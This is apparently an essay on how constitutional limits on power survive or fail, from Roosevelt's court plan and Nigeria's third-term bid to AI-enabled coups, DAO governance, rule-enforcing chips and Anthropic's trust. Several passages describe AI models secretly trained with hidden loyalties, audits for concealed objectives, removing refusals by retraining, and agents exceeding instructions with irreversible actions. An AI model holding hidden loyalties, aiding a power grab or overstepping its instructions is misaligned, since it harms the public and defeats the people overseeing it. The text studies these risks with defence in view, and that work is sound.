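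A less flattering explanation is that Roosevelt's allies had less reason to fight for extra seats once he was getting the rulings he wanted. On 29 March the court upheld a state minimum-wage law by five votes to four, and in April it upheld the New Deal's main labour law by the same margin. In May one of the conservative justices announced his retirement. The plan cannot have caused the swing vote in the minimum-wage case, because Justice Owen Roberts cast it in December 1936, before Roosevelt announced the plan. But the rulings could still have weakened support for the plan. Chance also played a part, because the Senate majority leader, Joseph Robinson, died in July while he was gathering votes for a compromise that would have added justices more slowly.

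The court kept its nine seats but gave up its narrow reading of federal power. By the end of 1941 Roosevelt had appointed seven of the nine justices to fill ordinary vacancies. The limit on the court's size may have held partly because he could get what he wanted without breaking it. It has faced no comparable test since. In 2021 some Democrats introduced a bill for thirteen justices, but their leaders never brought it to a vote.

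South Africa's government enlarged its highest court in 1955 with an ordinary majority in parliament. Roosevelt had the same kind of majority in Congress, but his plan to enlarge the Supreme Court failed. The outcomes may have differed because of who expected to suffer. Roosevelt's plan worried people on both sides of American politics. The South African government wanted to take Coloured voters off the common roll in the Cape, and the white voters who kept it in power had no reason to think they would be next.

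### A third term in Nigeria

Nigeria's presidential term limit was only seven years old when a president's allies tried to change it. The 1999 constitution allows a president two four-year terms. Olusegun Obasanjo won elections in 1999 and 2003, so he had to leave office in May 2007. In 2006 his supporters proposed a package of more than a hundred amendments, one of which would have let presidents and state governors serve a third term. The package needed the approval of two thirds of each house of the National Assembly and two thirds of the 36 state assemblies. Obasanjo's party had won 76 of the 109 Senate seats in 2003, three more than the 73 needed for a two-thirds majority.

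Senators debated the bill on live television, amid allegations that its supporters were offering large bribes. On 16 May 2006 the Senate refused by voice vote to give it a second reading, which ended the whole package. Obasanjo, who had never said publicly that he wanted a third term, accepted the result.

The decisive opposition came from inside his own party. Vice-President Atiku Abubakar wanted the presidency for himself. Many northern politicians expected it to return to the north after eight years under a southerner, in line with an informal understanding within the party. Versteeg and colleagues observe that term limits reassure ambitious politicians that they will get a chance at the top job, which gives them a reason to defend the limits. This kind of support does not need decades to grow. It existed as soon as somebody could plausibly hope to be the next president, and the constitution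 set the date when the office would open.

The two-thirds requirement made it easier for these rivals to win, because 37 senators could block the amendment, rather than the 55 needed under a simple majority. The Senate never recorded individual votes, so nobody can say whether the amendment would also have failed under a simple majority.

A strict amendment rule does little to protect a limit if hardly anyone wants to use the veto it provides. Rwanda's constitution required a three-quarters vote in each chamber of parliament, and then a referendum, to change the president's term of office. In 2015 parliament voted overwhelmingly to let Paul Kagame run again, and more than 98 per cent of voters agreed. The only party to challenge the change in court had no seats in parliament, and it lost the case.

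## What changes when AI systems do an institution's work?

Obasanjo's allies failed because they needed the votes of senators who had their own reasons to refuse. A leader who breaks or repeals a limit also needs people such as soldiers, clerks and engineers to carry out what he does next. AI systems that did their jobs could let him survive the joint resistance that brings down a ruler in Weingast's model.

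### Soldiers who move slowly

On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korea's President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. The constitution obliges a president to lift martial law if a majority of the Assembly demands it, so Yoon needed to keep the members from voting. The special forces commander later testified that Yoon had told him to have members dragged out of the chamber, an order his troops never carried out. Staff and citizens blocked the soldiers, and within three hours 190 of the 300 members had got in and voted unanimously to end martial law. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon in April 2025, it said the Assembly could vote so quickly because citizens had resisted and soldiers and police had carried out their orders half-heartedly.

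*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways in which security forces restrain a government. If the government treats them or their families too badly, they can overthrow it or stand aside while others do. They can also refuse particular orders, as whole units or individually. Automated surveillance and autonomous weapons would weaken both restraints, because a government that used them would need fewer people.

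In *How AI Destroys Institutions*, Hartzog and Silbey (2026) argue that an institution loses a source of moral courage when it replaces its staff with AI systems, because an AI system has nothing at stake and no reason to challenge a decision. They give the example of Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who in 1983 decided that a computer warning of American missiles was a false alarm and did not report an attack. They also mention whistleblowers, who risk their jobs to expose what their superiors are doing.

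Suppose the agency's director needs fifty people to carry out an unlawful order, and each has a 90 per cent chance of obeying. If they decide independently, the chance that all fifty obey is 0.9⁵⁰, or about half a per cent. If AI systems take over forty-five of the jobs and always obey, the chance rises to 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent. Real officials are less independent, since they watch their colleagues, and a director can often replace the few who refuse. Many people have also obeyed terrible orders. An AI system that reliably refused unlawful orders would restrain a leader better than a frightened conscript would.

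### AI-enabled coups

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought make the fullest case that a small group could exploit this change. They argue that anyone seizing power has always needed many people to cooperate, and that advanced AI could remove that need. They identify three dangers.

A leader could openly replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that are loyal to him and not to the law. A head of state might present this as an efficiency measure and then use the systems to stay in office after his term ended. Somebody could also train a system to behave normally while secretly serving a person or group. 80,000 Hours compares such systems to human spies and adds that they could pass their loyalties on to the models they help to build. If an army bought those models, that person or group would already control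 part of it.

The remaining danger is that a few people at an AI company or in a government might have exclusive access to the most capable systems, and could use them to plan strategy, design weapons or break into other people's computers. The dangers reinforce each other, since people with this access could also hide loyalties that nobody else had the tools to find.

Coup plotters might need to automate only part of an army. In several past coups, a few battalions were enough because the plotters persuaded other forces not to intervene, according to 80,000 Hours.

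Davidson and his colleagues propose safeguards for AI developers and governments. Developers should include rules against helping with coups in their government contracts and in the documents that govern their models' behaviour, and let independent groups test whether the models comply. They should also audit models for hidden loyalties, protect them from theft and tampering, including by senior staff, and share powerful capabilities with several independent parties. Governments should buy military AI from more than one supplier and build up technical expertise in the legislature as well as the executive. They should also ensure that no one person can direct enough military AI systems to stage a coup, a rule similar to the council of ninety's limit on the agency's director.

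In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and asked four auditing teams to identify that goal. The three teams that could inspect the model's internal workings and training data succeeded. The fourth could only send the model questions and read its answers, and it failed. An outside auditor's chances may therefore depend on how much access the company allows, and company leaders who had planted a hidden loyalty in its model could restrict that access.

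Some safeguards protect against one group by strengthening another. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi recorded in December 2025, Hadshar gave the example of a well-meaning company that secretly adds a way to disable its systems if a government uses them to seize power. An audit that removed all hidden loyalties would remove that check too. Similarly, government oversight of AI companies makes a coup by a company less likely but gives officials more opportunity to abuse the technology.

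Nobody has yet staged a coup of this kind, and Hadshar said she would not worry about extreme concentration of power if AI stopped improving. Companies already use some models internally without releasing them, which is a mild form of exclusive access. The rest of the argument is a forecast that depends on AI systems becoming able to replace most of the people a coup now requires.

### Rule changes that nobody has time to read

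Opponents can also lose because they run out of time. El Salvador's deputies removed presidential term limits within hours, without AI. An institution that used AI to draft its rules could produce far more proposals than its critics could study, even if it held each one for as long as the law required. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI systems to let governments put new regulations into effect almost instantly, and warn that laws may become so complex that people can no longer deal with them directly. 80,000 Hours argues that if events move fast enough, an election every four or five years has little influence on them.

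Critics can use AI too. The faction's forty-four busy opponents on the council might miss its change from "sixty" to "forty-six" if it were buried in a thousand pages of technical amendments. Software that compared the draft with the existing rules could find the change in minutes and list every limit that depended on the clause.

AI could also make a limit easier to monitor. Suppose the director breaks the two-signature rule ten times in a year, and auditors have time to check a random 1 per cent of his instructions. The chance that they miss every breach is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90 per cent. An AI system that checked all the instructions would probably find at least one breach. But the auditors would need complete records, and the director might control those as well.

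Once people know about a breach, AI might help them organise against it. Hadshar told Qureshi that if such tools let large numbers of people coordinate quickly, the majority could become more powerful than it has ever been. She also said that the same tools would work for people planning a coup. She favours, among other measures, giving several branches of government access to the best systems, so that a legislature or court can check what the executive tells it.

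All these uses help people notice and respond to a threat, but they don't give them the votes or leverage to stop it. The Salvadoran opposition fully understood the change to Article 248 but had only three votes, too few to block it.

### One model behind several approvals

Suppose repealing the limit on the director requires the consent of the council, the regional assemblies and the audit board, and all of them ask the same AI model whether a proposal is safe. Someone who tampered with that model could mislead them all at once, and adding another approver that uses the same model would hardly help. Even without tampering, if the model missed a harmful clause, each body would receive the same wrong advice and might take the others' agreement as confirmation.

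80,000 Hours describes a fictional American council, set up to oversee AI development, whose security software, data analysis and AI advisers all come from a company called Apex. Apex holds only three of the nine seats, but its systems subtly favour its interests when they draft proposals and evaluate options, and less advanced models can't detect the bias. When the president tries to block a merger that Apex wants, the council's economic models predict disaster and he backs down. Every vote in the story is formally valid, and an outsider could not detect this kind of capture by looking at who held the seats.

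Buying AI systems from several suppliers may give less independence than it seems to. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared the mistakes of more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). In one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. More accurate models had especially similar errors, even when different companies had built them. Two assemblies using rival products might therefore overlook the same clause.

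Suppliers also share hardware. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia accounted for 83 per cent of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, that the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced semiconductors, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. Models that run on the same chips can still give different advice, so the greater danger is that a few companies, or the governments with power over them, could cut off an institution that had come to depend on AI.

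A supplier can also act as a check on the government it serves. In early 2026 Anthropic, which had a $200 million federal contract, clashed with the Pentagon and the White House because it did not want its models used to target people with autonomous drones or for mass surveillance of American citizens, according to Fast Company Middle East. In effect the company was refusing in advance work that individual soldiers or analysts might once have had to refuse. Such a refusal has most force when the government has no other supplier. Using several suppliers protects a government against hidden loyalties, but it also makes it easier to replace a supplier that objects.

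### A state that does not need its citizens

If AI systems did a government's work, the government could become much harder to restrain, even without a coup or any change to its rules. Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions serve people both because people deliberately influence them, for example by voting, and because institutions depend on people's work. This dependence is easy to overlook because no large society has ever existed without it.

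States need taxes from productive workers, so they have an interest in educating them and keeping them healthy. States also need motivated soldiers, which has been one reason for extending political rights, and they rely on most people obeying most laws without being forced to. As AI systems do more of the work, a state could draw its revenue from the companies that own them and its security from machines. Its leaders would then lose less by neglecting the public, and protests or strikes would do them less harm.

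Kulveit and colleagues think governments would move in this direction even if nobody planned it. A state that kept people in its army and offices might fall behind rivals that didn't, and AI systems would be cheaper than officials and less likely to build up power of their own. Companies that profited from automation could add to the pressure by using their wealth to influence policy and public opinion. They concede that nobody has a convincing plan to prevent this.

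Hadshar described to Qureshi a possible future for the United States in which elections continue, but small groups in the parties choose the candidates with the help of biased AI systems run by technology companies. Few people have jobs, and whoever promises the most generous state benefits wins. Voters are content because they are getting richer, while a small group of oligarchs decides on foreign policy and investment. The wording of a constitutional limit on power could stay the same throughout.

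The nearest historical comparison is with rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and so depend less on taxing their people. Kulveit and colleagues cite research suggesting that such governments are freer to ignore the public and can buy the loyalty of elites and the army. But political scientists disagree about how strong this effect is. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods and found no general tendency for oil and minerals to make them less democratic. Norway was a democracy when it discovered oil in 1969 and has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can survive a windfall. But Norway still needs people to run its economy, staff its offices and serve in its army, while the argument about AI concerns a state that doesn't need them for any of this.

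*Why do we need social singularity?*, a critique published in August 2026, argues that accounts of gradual disempowerment also assume that AI keeps improving without interruption while people lose influence. A society in serious disorder might not be able to keep building better AI systems, so the process could stall before it was complete.

### Offices without dissenters

Hartzog and Silbey think the damage starts much earlier, with ordinary office software. They argue that staff who hand difficult tasks to AI lose the skills to do them, and that people who deal mainly with machines lose the trust in colleagues that an institution needs. They also argue that automation hides rules. If an AI filter decides which medical bills an insurer will pay, a patient learns that the cost has gone up but may never find out why. Nobody inside or outside the company then gets to question the rule as it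 is applied.

People can defend a limit on power only if they know what it is and notice when somebody breaks it. If software approves the director's instructions according to settings that only he can see, he could change what counts as a valid second signature without the council knowing.

Hartzog and Silbey cite as evidence the Department of Government Efficiency, or DOGE, which the Trump administration set up in 2025. It used AI to monitor federal employees and combined data that agencies had deliberately kept apart, and they say it eliminated jobs whose holders might have resisted questionable decisions. They also mention Elsa, an AI system at the American drug regulator, which employees said had invented studies. But DOGE also had political backing and could get staff dismissed, so it is hard to say how much of its power came from AI. Elsa's mistakes are evidence of unreliable software,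 and better models may make fewer of them. The argument about dissent applies even to a system that makes no mistakes, because it would still replace the clerk who might have objected.

Andrew Perlman, a law school dean, replied that the article compares AI with institutions as they are supposed to work, while many real ones serve people badly. He argued that someone who can't afford a lawyer has to choose between imperfect help from AI and no help at all. The legal scholar Paul Horwitz, who discusses both pieces in Jotwell, thinks the article is right to look beyond what institutions produce to the norms that hold them together. But he observes that people's commitment to institutional roles was weakening before AI arrived, and suggests AI may be speeding up a decline that had other causes.

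### Does AI spread too slowly to matter?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change society over decades. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing a method, building useful products with it, and getting people to adopt the products, each of which happens at its own pace. A new model may pass an examination years before a hospital or ministry can rely on it, because the organisation first has to learn where the model fails, retrain its staff and change its procedures. Sometimes the law has to change too.

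In *AI Normal Technology*, a presentation of the same thesis, Narayanan uses the electrification of factories as a comparison. Owners at first replaced a central steam engine with a central electric motor and gained little. The large gains came decades later, after they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory floor. A review in Jotwell sums up the point by saying that nobody can speed up this sort of change just by buying more chips.

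If they are right, institutions will have time to notice which supports they are losing and to replace them. Other people's failed predictions give their view some support. Their later *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* points out that many people expected AI to be used to manipulate elections, and that this has not happened. But it adds that the effects of AI companions and flattering chatbots surprised most observers, and that nobody knows what effects even today's systems will have over the next few years.

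Evidence from the United States government partly supports them. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* draws on agencies' lists of their AI uses from 2023 to 2025 and on interviews with current and former technologists at eight agencies. Adoption sped up considerably but remained concentrated in a few large agencies. Shortages of skilled staff, a cautious culture, procurement and funding problems, and public distrust slowed it elsewhere. In the wider economy, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a third of organisations expected AI to reduce their workforce within a year, and almost half expected little or no change. Large job losses had not yet appeared in overall employment figures.

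AI companies have moved faster. In August 2025 Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers for *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic*. They said they used its Claude models in about 60 per cent of their work, though more than half said they could fully delegate at most a fifth of it. These were employees' own estimates, and models have improved a lot since then, so both figures are probably too low for 2026. Programmers at an AI company are unusually well placed to adopt AI, so their experience is a poor guide to how a tax office would use it. It is still useful evidence about AI companies, where, according to Davidson and his colleagues, a hidden loyalty would begin.

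Slow AI adoption is more reassuring about the risk that a state will stop needing its citizens than about the risk of a coup. The first can't happen until AI does most of the work in the economy and the government, which could take decades if Narayanan and Kapoor are right. A coup would need AI in only a few places, such as an army, a police force and the company that supplies them, and these could automate quickly while average adoption across all agencies or employers stayed low.

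Some of the obstacles Brookings found are also likely to last longer than others. A shortage of skilled staff may take years to fix, but a leader can order cautious officials to hurry or exempt a project from procurement rules. The agency's director could use the council's money to automate his own staff's work without waiting for the rest of the country, and the procurement office could delay him only while he lacked the power to overrule it.

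## Can software, chips or trained models hold a rule in place?

A procurement rule restrains an agency's director only while officials apply it. Engineers have tried to remove that dependence by building rules into software, computer chips and AI models, so that a forbidden action fails even if every official would have allowed it. But anyone who can rewrite the software, make new chips or retrain the models may be able to change the rule.

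### Votes that carry themselves out

A blockchain is a record that many computers keep jointly, so that no single owner can alter it. Some blockchains, most famously Ethereum, also store programs that hold money and run automatically. People have used these programs to set up *decentralised autonomous organisations*, or DAOs, whose amendment rules are part of the code. Members usually vote in proportion to the tokens they own, much as shareholders do with shares. If a proposal gets enough votes, the program carries it out, for example by paying out funds or replacing part of its own code.

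In a DAO, a program carries out the result of a vote, so no clerk can ignore the voting threshold. Schneider, in *Constitutional agents for online governance*, calls such mechanisms deterministic, because the same inputs always produce the same result. He borrows the term "credible neutrality" from Vitalik Buterin, a founder of Ethereum, for the trust that people can place in a system too rigid to favour anyone. But the program will also carry out a formally valid order that is plainly fraudulent, which a clerk could have refused. Anyone can buy voting tokens, and sometimes borrow them, so many DAOs use a *timelock*, which makes the program wait a few days after a successful vote before acting on it.

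In April 2022, Beanstalk, a DAO that ran a digital currency, lost most of the money in its care. Its ordinary proposals took days to come into force, but its code also had an emergency procedure that let a large majority put a proposal into effect early. Somebody proposed transferring the funds to their own account and waited out the short period that the emergency procedure required. Then, in a single transaction, they took out a huge loan, exchanged it for voting power, passed the proposal and repaid the loan. The emergency procedure was the weakest part of the rules, because someone who could borrow enough money could briefly hold a supermajority. Many DAOs count only tokens that a voter held before voting opened, which blocks this use of a loan but doesn't stop someone from buying enough tokens in advance.

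Ethereum's users have also set aside a result that code produced. In 2016 an attacker exploited a flaw in an investment fund called The DAO and moved a large part of its money. The code kept the attacker from withdrawing it for several weeks, which gave everyone else time to argue about what to do. Ethereum's developers then released a new version of the network's software that returned the money to investors. Most of the people running the network installed it, while a minority kept the old version, which survives as Ethereum Classic. Hart's point about acceptance applies here too, because code settles who owns what only while people keep running it. Persuading thousands of scattered operators to install new software is hard, but it would be easier if a few companies ran most of the computers.

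### A delay that grows with the objections

Lido, a DAO on Ethereum, adopted a more elaborate delay in 2025. Its users hand over ether, Ethereum's currency, and Lido *stakes* it, locking it up as a deposit that helps secure the network and earns a return. In exchange, they get stETH, a token that is a claim on their ether. But only holders of a different token, LDO, can propose changes and vote for them, according to The Block's *Lido DAO votes to enable dual governance, giving stakers veto power*. Someone who bought enough LDO could therefore rewrite the rules that protect users' ether.

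Lido's *LIP-28 Dual Governance* sets out the new design, which lets users object to a change by depositing their stETH in a holding account.

| Deposits by objectors, as a share of all ether staked with Lido | What happens to the change |
|---|---|
| Below 1% | It can take effect after 3 days |
| From 1% to 10% | It waits between 5 and 45 days, and longer deposits of stETH pile up the longer the wait |
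| 10% or more | It waits until every objector has withdrawn their ether |

Lido's delay depends on objections from people outside the voting body, unlike the lengthening delay imagined for the council of ninety, so even a faction with nearly every vote could face a long wait. In El Salvador, such a rule would have counted voters' objections too. One of Lido's users asked whether a disgruntled staker could use the system to block useful changes for a time. The reply was that locking up 1 per cent of all the staked ether would be an expensive way to delay a change by a few days.

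The users got what Lido's *Dual Governance 101* calls a "guaranteed exit". This is not a true veto, despite The Block's headline, because LDO holders can go ahead once the objectors have left. A guaranteed exit suits an organisation people can leave, but a firm that the imagined agency audits cannot withdraw from the agency's jurisdiction. It would therefore gain little from a delay that ended when the objectors had gone.

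LDO holders approved the design at the end of June 2025 by about 53.6 million tokens to 20,000. The votes in favour were only 5.35 per cent of all tokens, which was enough for a quorum.

Lido also built in a way to switch the protection off in case the new code had a dangerous flaw. Any four of the seven keyholders can declare an emergency, and any five can then restore plain token voting. Three keyholders come from Lido's own teams and four from outside security organisations, so Lido's people would need two outsiders to disable the delay. This power was due to expire on 20 June 2026, but Lido proposed extending it for a year because AI-assisted auditing tools were finding software flaws faster than before, including some in Lido's own code. Token holders had to decide on the extension in a single vote with three unrelated items, including a higher spending limit, according to *What the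 vote is about*, a guide to checking the proposal.

An expiry date can also remove a safeguard. The ENS DAO, which runs a system of names for Ethereum accounts, gave a security council the power to cancel harmful proposals, but only until 24 July 2026. A proposal by avsa.eth, *Renewal of the Security Council (Term 2)*, would have extended that power by two years, but the DAO's records list it as rejected. Lido's case was different because the power that would have ended through inaction was a power to remove protection.

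### Chips that need several signatures

Rules in hardware are harder to rewrite than rules in software. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose AI chips that would enforce rules agreed among states, such as a ban on training very large models without safety tests. A second processor would check what each chip was doing, and both would sit inside a casing that disabled the device if anyone tampered with it. They doubt that governments would adopt such chips unless governments came to see AI as comparable in danger to nuclear technology.

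In the simplest version, a few named approvers, probably major states or groups of states, each hold a secret digital key. The factory builds the matching public keys into the chip, which accepts new rules only if every approver has signed them. Any approver can therefore stop the others from turning the system against it. But the rules can only be as strict as the least worried approver will accept, and each additional approver slows agreement.

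The alternative is to let a supermajority of states change the rules, with *k* of *n* votes. Blocking a change then takes *n* − *k* + 1 votes, or 34 if there are 100 votes and the threshold is 67. (Aarne and Petrie give *n* − *k*, but 33 votes against would leave 67 in favour.) The other states could collude against a state with fewer than 34 votes by slowing down the type of chip or model it mainly uses, perhaps to force it to share its technology. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect major states to demand enough votes to block changes alone, so that in practice any change would need the approval of each of them. At most two states can hold 34 of 100 votes each, so giving each of three rival powers a veto would require a threshold of at least 68.

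They also see a case for leaving every state exposed, because a supermajority could then restrain any state that was becoming too powerful. States might accept this if none knew which of them would be restrained.

In most constitutions, a veto keeps the existing rule in force, but a veto over these chips' rules could shut down every chip. Each set of rules would expire after perhaps three months, so that nobody could escape a stricter version by not installing it. If the approvers hadn't agreed on a replacement by then, every chip would lock, so each approver could demand concessions in exchange for its signature. An approver that had secretly learned to bypass the controls on its own chips could refuse to sign and disable everyone else's.

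Aarne and Petrie would therefore let some share of the approvers, such as a majority, extend the current rules. If one signature were enough, a state could publicly agree to stricter rules while secretly extending the old ones for its own data centres. Possible remedies include having chips report which version they are running and having the approvers' signing devices number every signature.

Aarne and Petrie also consider rules about future rules, the hardware counterpart of unamendable clauses. A precise test for whether a new rule unfairly disadvantages a particular state is hard to write. A *ratchet*, which lets rules become only more permissive, is easier to build, because it can work by letting owners decline any update. But then nobody could make owners fix a security flaw or accept a restriction when a new danger appeared.

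All of this depends on trusting whoever makes the chips. Aarne and Petrie mention suspicions that America's National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards. Among other checks, they suggest inspecting one in every thousand finished devices, chosen at random. If a batch contained 1,000 compromised devices, the chance of finding at least one would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63 per cent.

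A state might still try to break out, and Aarne and Petrie use a simple model to work out when it would. Each of two rivals values keeping the agreement at 1, winning an unrestricted AI race at *w*, and either losing the race or suffering a catastrophe at 0. The race causes a catastrophe with probability *d*. If there is no catastrophe, the state that breaks out first wins with probability *p*. That state does better to keep the agreement as long as *w*(1 − *d*)*p* is less than 1. If *d* is 10 per cent, keeping the agreement is better when *p* is below 74 per cent for a *w* of 1.5, or below 56 per cent for a *w* of 2.

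Building the rules into chips could make such an agreement less stable. A state that cracked its own chips would race rivals whose chips still enforced the rules, and this raises *p*. If the chips only reported violations, the rivals could respond at once. Aarne and Petrie tentatively conclude that an agreement based on verification would last longer, if verification is enough to deal with the danger. The hardware limit would still have to be self-enforcing among the states that own the chips.

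### Rules trained into a model

AI developers write long documents about how their models should behave and train the models on them. *Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) describes one such method, Constitutional AI. A model first learns from answers revised to fit the document, then gets feedback based on the document instead of human ratings.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models is nearly 30,000 words of plain prose by Schneider's count. It tells the models to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. OpenAI's counterpart, the Model Spec, rules out uses such as mass surveillance and eroding people's participation in civic life. If models reliably followed such instructions, their refusals would replace some of those that a leader now risks from soldiers and clerks.

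Somebody has to decide what "illegitimately" means in each case. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) compares models to judges because both apply general principles to unforeseen situations and can learn from earlier cases as well as from rules. A developer could therefore change what a principle means in practice by training the model on different examples, without amending the published text.

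In a 2025 article on law-following AI, Cullen O'Keefe and co-authors proposed a different standard, under which AI agents should refuse to break the law even when the person they work for orders it. Otherwise, they argued, governments and companies could acquire henchmen more obedient than any human. The standard would help against a director who ignored a limit, but because it leaves legislatures and courts to decide what is forbidden, it would not help against repeal. Once the council's faction had removed the limit, a law-following system would treat the director's sole command as lawful.

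*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes checking each act of an AI agent against the law in force at that moment, using an independent registry that ties every agent to a legally responsible person. Under this design, a repeal could change the checks on every registered agent as soon as it took effect. The paper lists who should govern the registry as an open question.

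A model trained to judge legitimacy for itself could keep refusing after the repeal, but it would then be overruling a lawful vote on the authority of the company that trained it. For example, a model asked to help draft Hungary's amendment of July 2026 would have been in the awkward position of deciding whether removing President Sulyok damaged the rule of law or helped to repair it.

Developers can revise these documents and retrain their models, so the protection depends on who controls the developer. Anyone who holds a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can retrain it, and some companies publish their models' weights. A modest amount of further training can remove a model's refusals. Rules in models can also fail when nobody has changed them. Blycha and colleagues point to incidents in which agents exceeded their instructions and took irreversible actions, which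 is one reason to put a separate check between an agent and whatever it controls.

### Cheap changes and costly ones

Ghoroghi (2026), in *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment*, applies that idea to AI agents that run buildings. A program he calls a verifier checks every command against two tiers of rules before it reaches the equipment. An ordinary rule keeps rooms between 21 and 26 degrees, and the tenants' agent can relax this by a degree by recording its consent. An entrenched rule forbids anything above 28 degrees in occupied rooms. Changing this rule requires notice, the consent of every class of people affected, and a human's approval.

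In his worked example, an office building gets a request from the electricity grid to cut its demand on a summer afternoon. The building's agent proposes to cool the rooms less. The verifier predicts a peak of 27.5 degrees, adds a 1-degree margin of error, and blocks the plan because 28.5 is over the temperature limit. A milder plan, with a predicted peak of 26.9, passes at 27.9 with the same margin.

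The margin of error matters as much as the ceiling. If somebody cut the margin to 0.4 degrees, the original plan would come in under the ceiling at 27.9, even though nobody had amended the entrenched rule. The plan would still break the ordinary rule. Ghoroghi wants auditors to be able to inspect the margins and every software change to be recorded, since "entrenchment is meaningless if the enforcement layer can be altered silently." The council's sixty-vote threshold had the same flaw, but anyone could read the weaker clause in the rulebook.

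Beltoft and colleagues propose dividing the constitutions of publicly owned national AI models into tiers. Commitments based on human rights and democratic values would stay relatively fixed, while the rest would be easier to revise. Each provision would be labeled as settled, contested, or deliberately left open. For a contested provision, the text would include the minority's wording beside the majority's. If one group's wording was repeatedly the minority version, auditors would have a sign that somebody had captured the process.

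They tested the process in a simulation with 1,000 citizens and a committee of fifty, half developers and half citizens chosen by lot. Some citizens tried to get harmful provisions adopted. In at least 95 per cent of runs, at least nine tenths of the adopted provisions were harmless, as long as these citizens made up no more than 55 per cent of the population.

The simulation assumed that every developer was honest, so its result offers no reassurance about capture by the developers. When at least three quarters of the citizens were hostile, practically every adopted provision was harmful in the typical run if developers held a quarter of the seats or fewer, and practically none was if they held three quarters. The simulation also made a fifth of newly settled provisions permanent, including any harmful ones that the committee had let through by mistake.

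### When the rule is wrong

Ethereum's users could rescue the investors in 2016 because they could still replace the software. More capable AI could remove such opportunities. In *AGI and lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do the intellectual work people do, would make it possible to preserve a detailed set of values exactly. Institutions built on such AI could then pursue those values competently for millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

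Human institutions drift because their members die and their successors read the rules differently. Engineers can copy an AI system exactly and use error-correcting codes to detect any later change. An institution could also keep the original system and consult it whenever newer ones disagreed about what a rule meant. The institution would have to be strong enough to defeat rebels and outside attackers. Finnveden and colleagues think it could be if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up, but they don't claim that this will happen.

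Even a small annual chance of change adds up over long periods. A rule with a 1 per cent chance of ending each year has about one chance in 23,000 of lasting a thousand years. If technology cut the annual chance to one in a million, the rule would have a 99.9 per cent chance of lasting that long, whether or not it was a good rule. If such a system had enforced the Corwin Amendment, Americans might never have found a lawful way to abolish slavery nationally.

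Either side on the council of ninety could use the same technology to protect a victory. If the faction repealed the ban on sole command and then locked in the director's power, it would need its forty-six votes only once.

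## Who can undo the limits built into Anthropic?

Claude's trained refusal to help anyone seize power will last only if the people who control Anthropic want to keep it or somebody else can stop them from removing it. Anthropic gave part of that job to an independent trust that chooses directors. In the autumn of 2026, before selling shares to the public, it also gave its founders a special share that carries a majority of the votes on most matters stockholders decide.

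### A purpose written into the charter

In an ordinary corporation, stockholders elect the directors, who appoint the chief executive. Stockholders can also remove or sue directors. When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it argued that these powers push directors to put stockholders' financial interests first. It thought this was unsuitable for an AI developer, whose decisions could greatly harm or help people who have no contract with the company and so cannot bargain with it.

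Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance profit against the interests of people the company affects and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. In an article carried by Boston 25 News, the law professor Stavros Gadinis uses Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter to illustrate how this differs from an ordinary corporation. Musk offered so much more than Twitter was worth that its directors would have breached their duty to stockholders by refusing, even if they had thought him the wrong owner for a public forum. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed other considerations.

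Anthropic's legal form, the public benefit corporation, lets directors put the public first but does little to make them do it, since only stockholders can sue them for neglecting the public. It is also fairly easy to abandon. Unless the charter requires more, the board and a majority of the voting stock can convert the company into an ordinary corporation. Delaware required two thirds of the stock until its legislature removed that rule in 2020.

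### Trustees who choose directors

Anthropic therefore created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of five trustees with no financial stake in the company. The trust holds Class T stock, which has no claim on profits but lets the trustees elect and remove some directors. At first they could choose one of five directors, and the number was to rise in stages to three. According to Kingston, a professor of business ethics, the trust's appointees became a majority of the board in April 2026, when Vas Narasimhan, head of the drug company Novartis, joined it.

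Anthropic's board chose the first trustees, and the trustees have chosen their own successors. Trustees serve one-year terms, which the other trustees can renew. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, compare this arrangement with how a non-profit hospital's directors appoint each other. All three were outside lawyers for Anthropic and helped design the trust.

Most trusts have beneficiaries, who can go to court if the trustees neglect them. Anthropic's trust instead serves a purpose, the same one as the company's, so the trust agreement had to name someone else to enforce it. It names the company and groups of stockholders who have held enough stock for long enough. A member of the public who thought the trustees were ignoring a danger would have no right to enforce the agreement.

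### The original ways to change the trust

Anthropic called the trust an experiment and expected to find mistakes in it, so it allowed amendments. The trustees could agree on changes with the stockholders. They could also agree on changes with the directors, but only until the trust gained the power to elect most of the board. After that, the trustees would have been negotiating over their own powers with directors they had picked.

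Stockholders could also act without the trustees if a large enough supermajority agreed. Morley and colleagues describe this as a failsafe protecting stockholders from the trustees. The required supermajority grew over time because Anthropic expected to need fewer corrections as it gained experience, and expected the stakes to rise as its models became more powerful.

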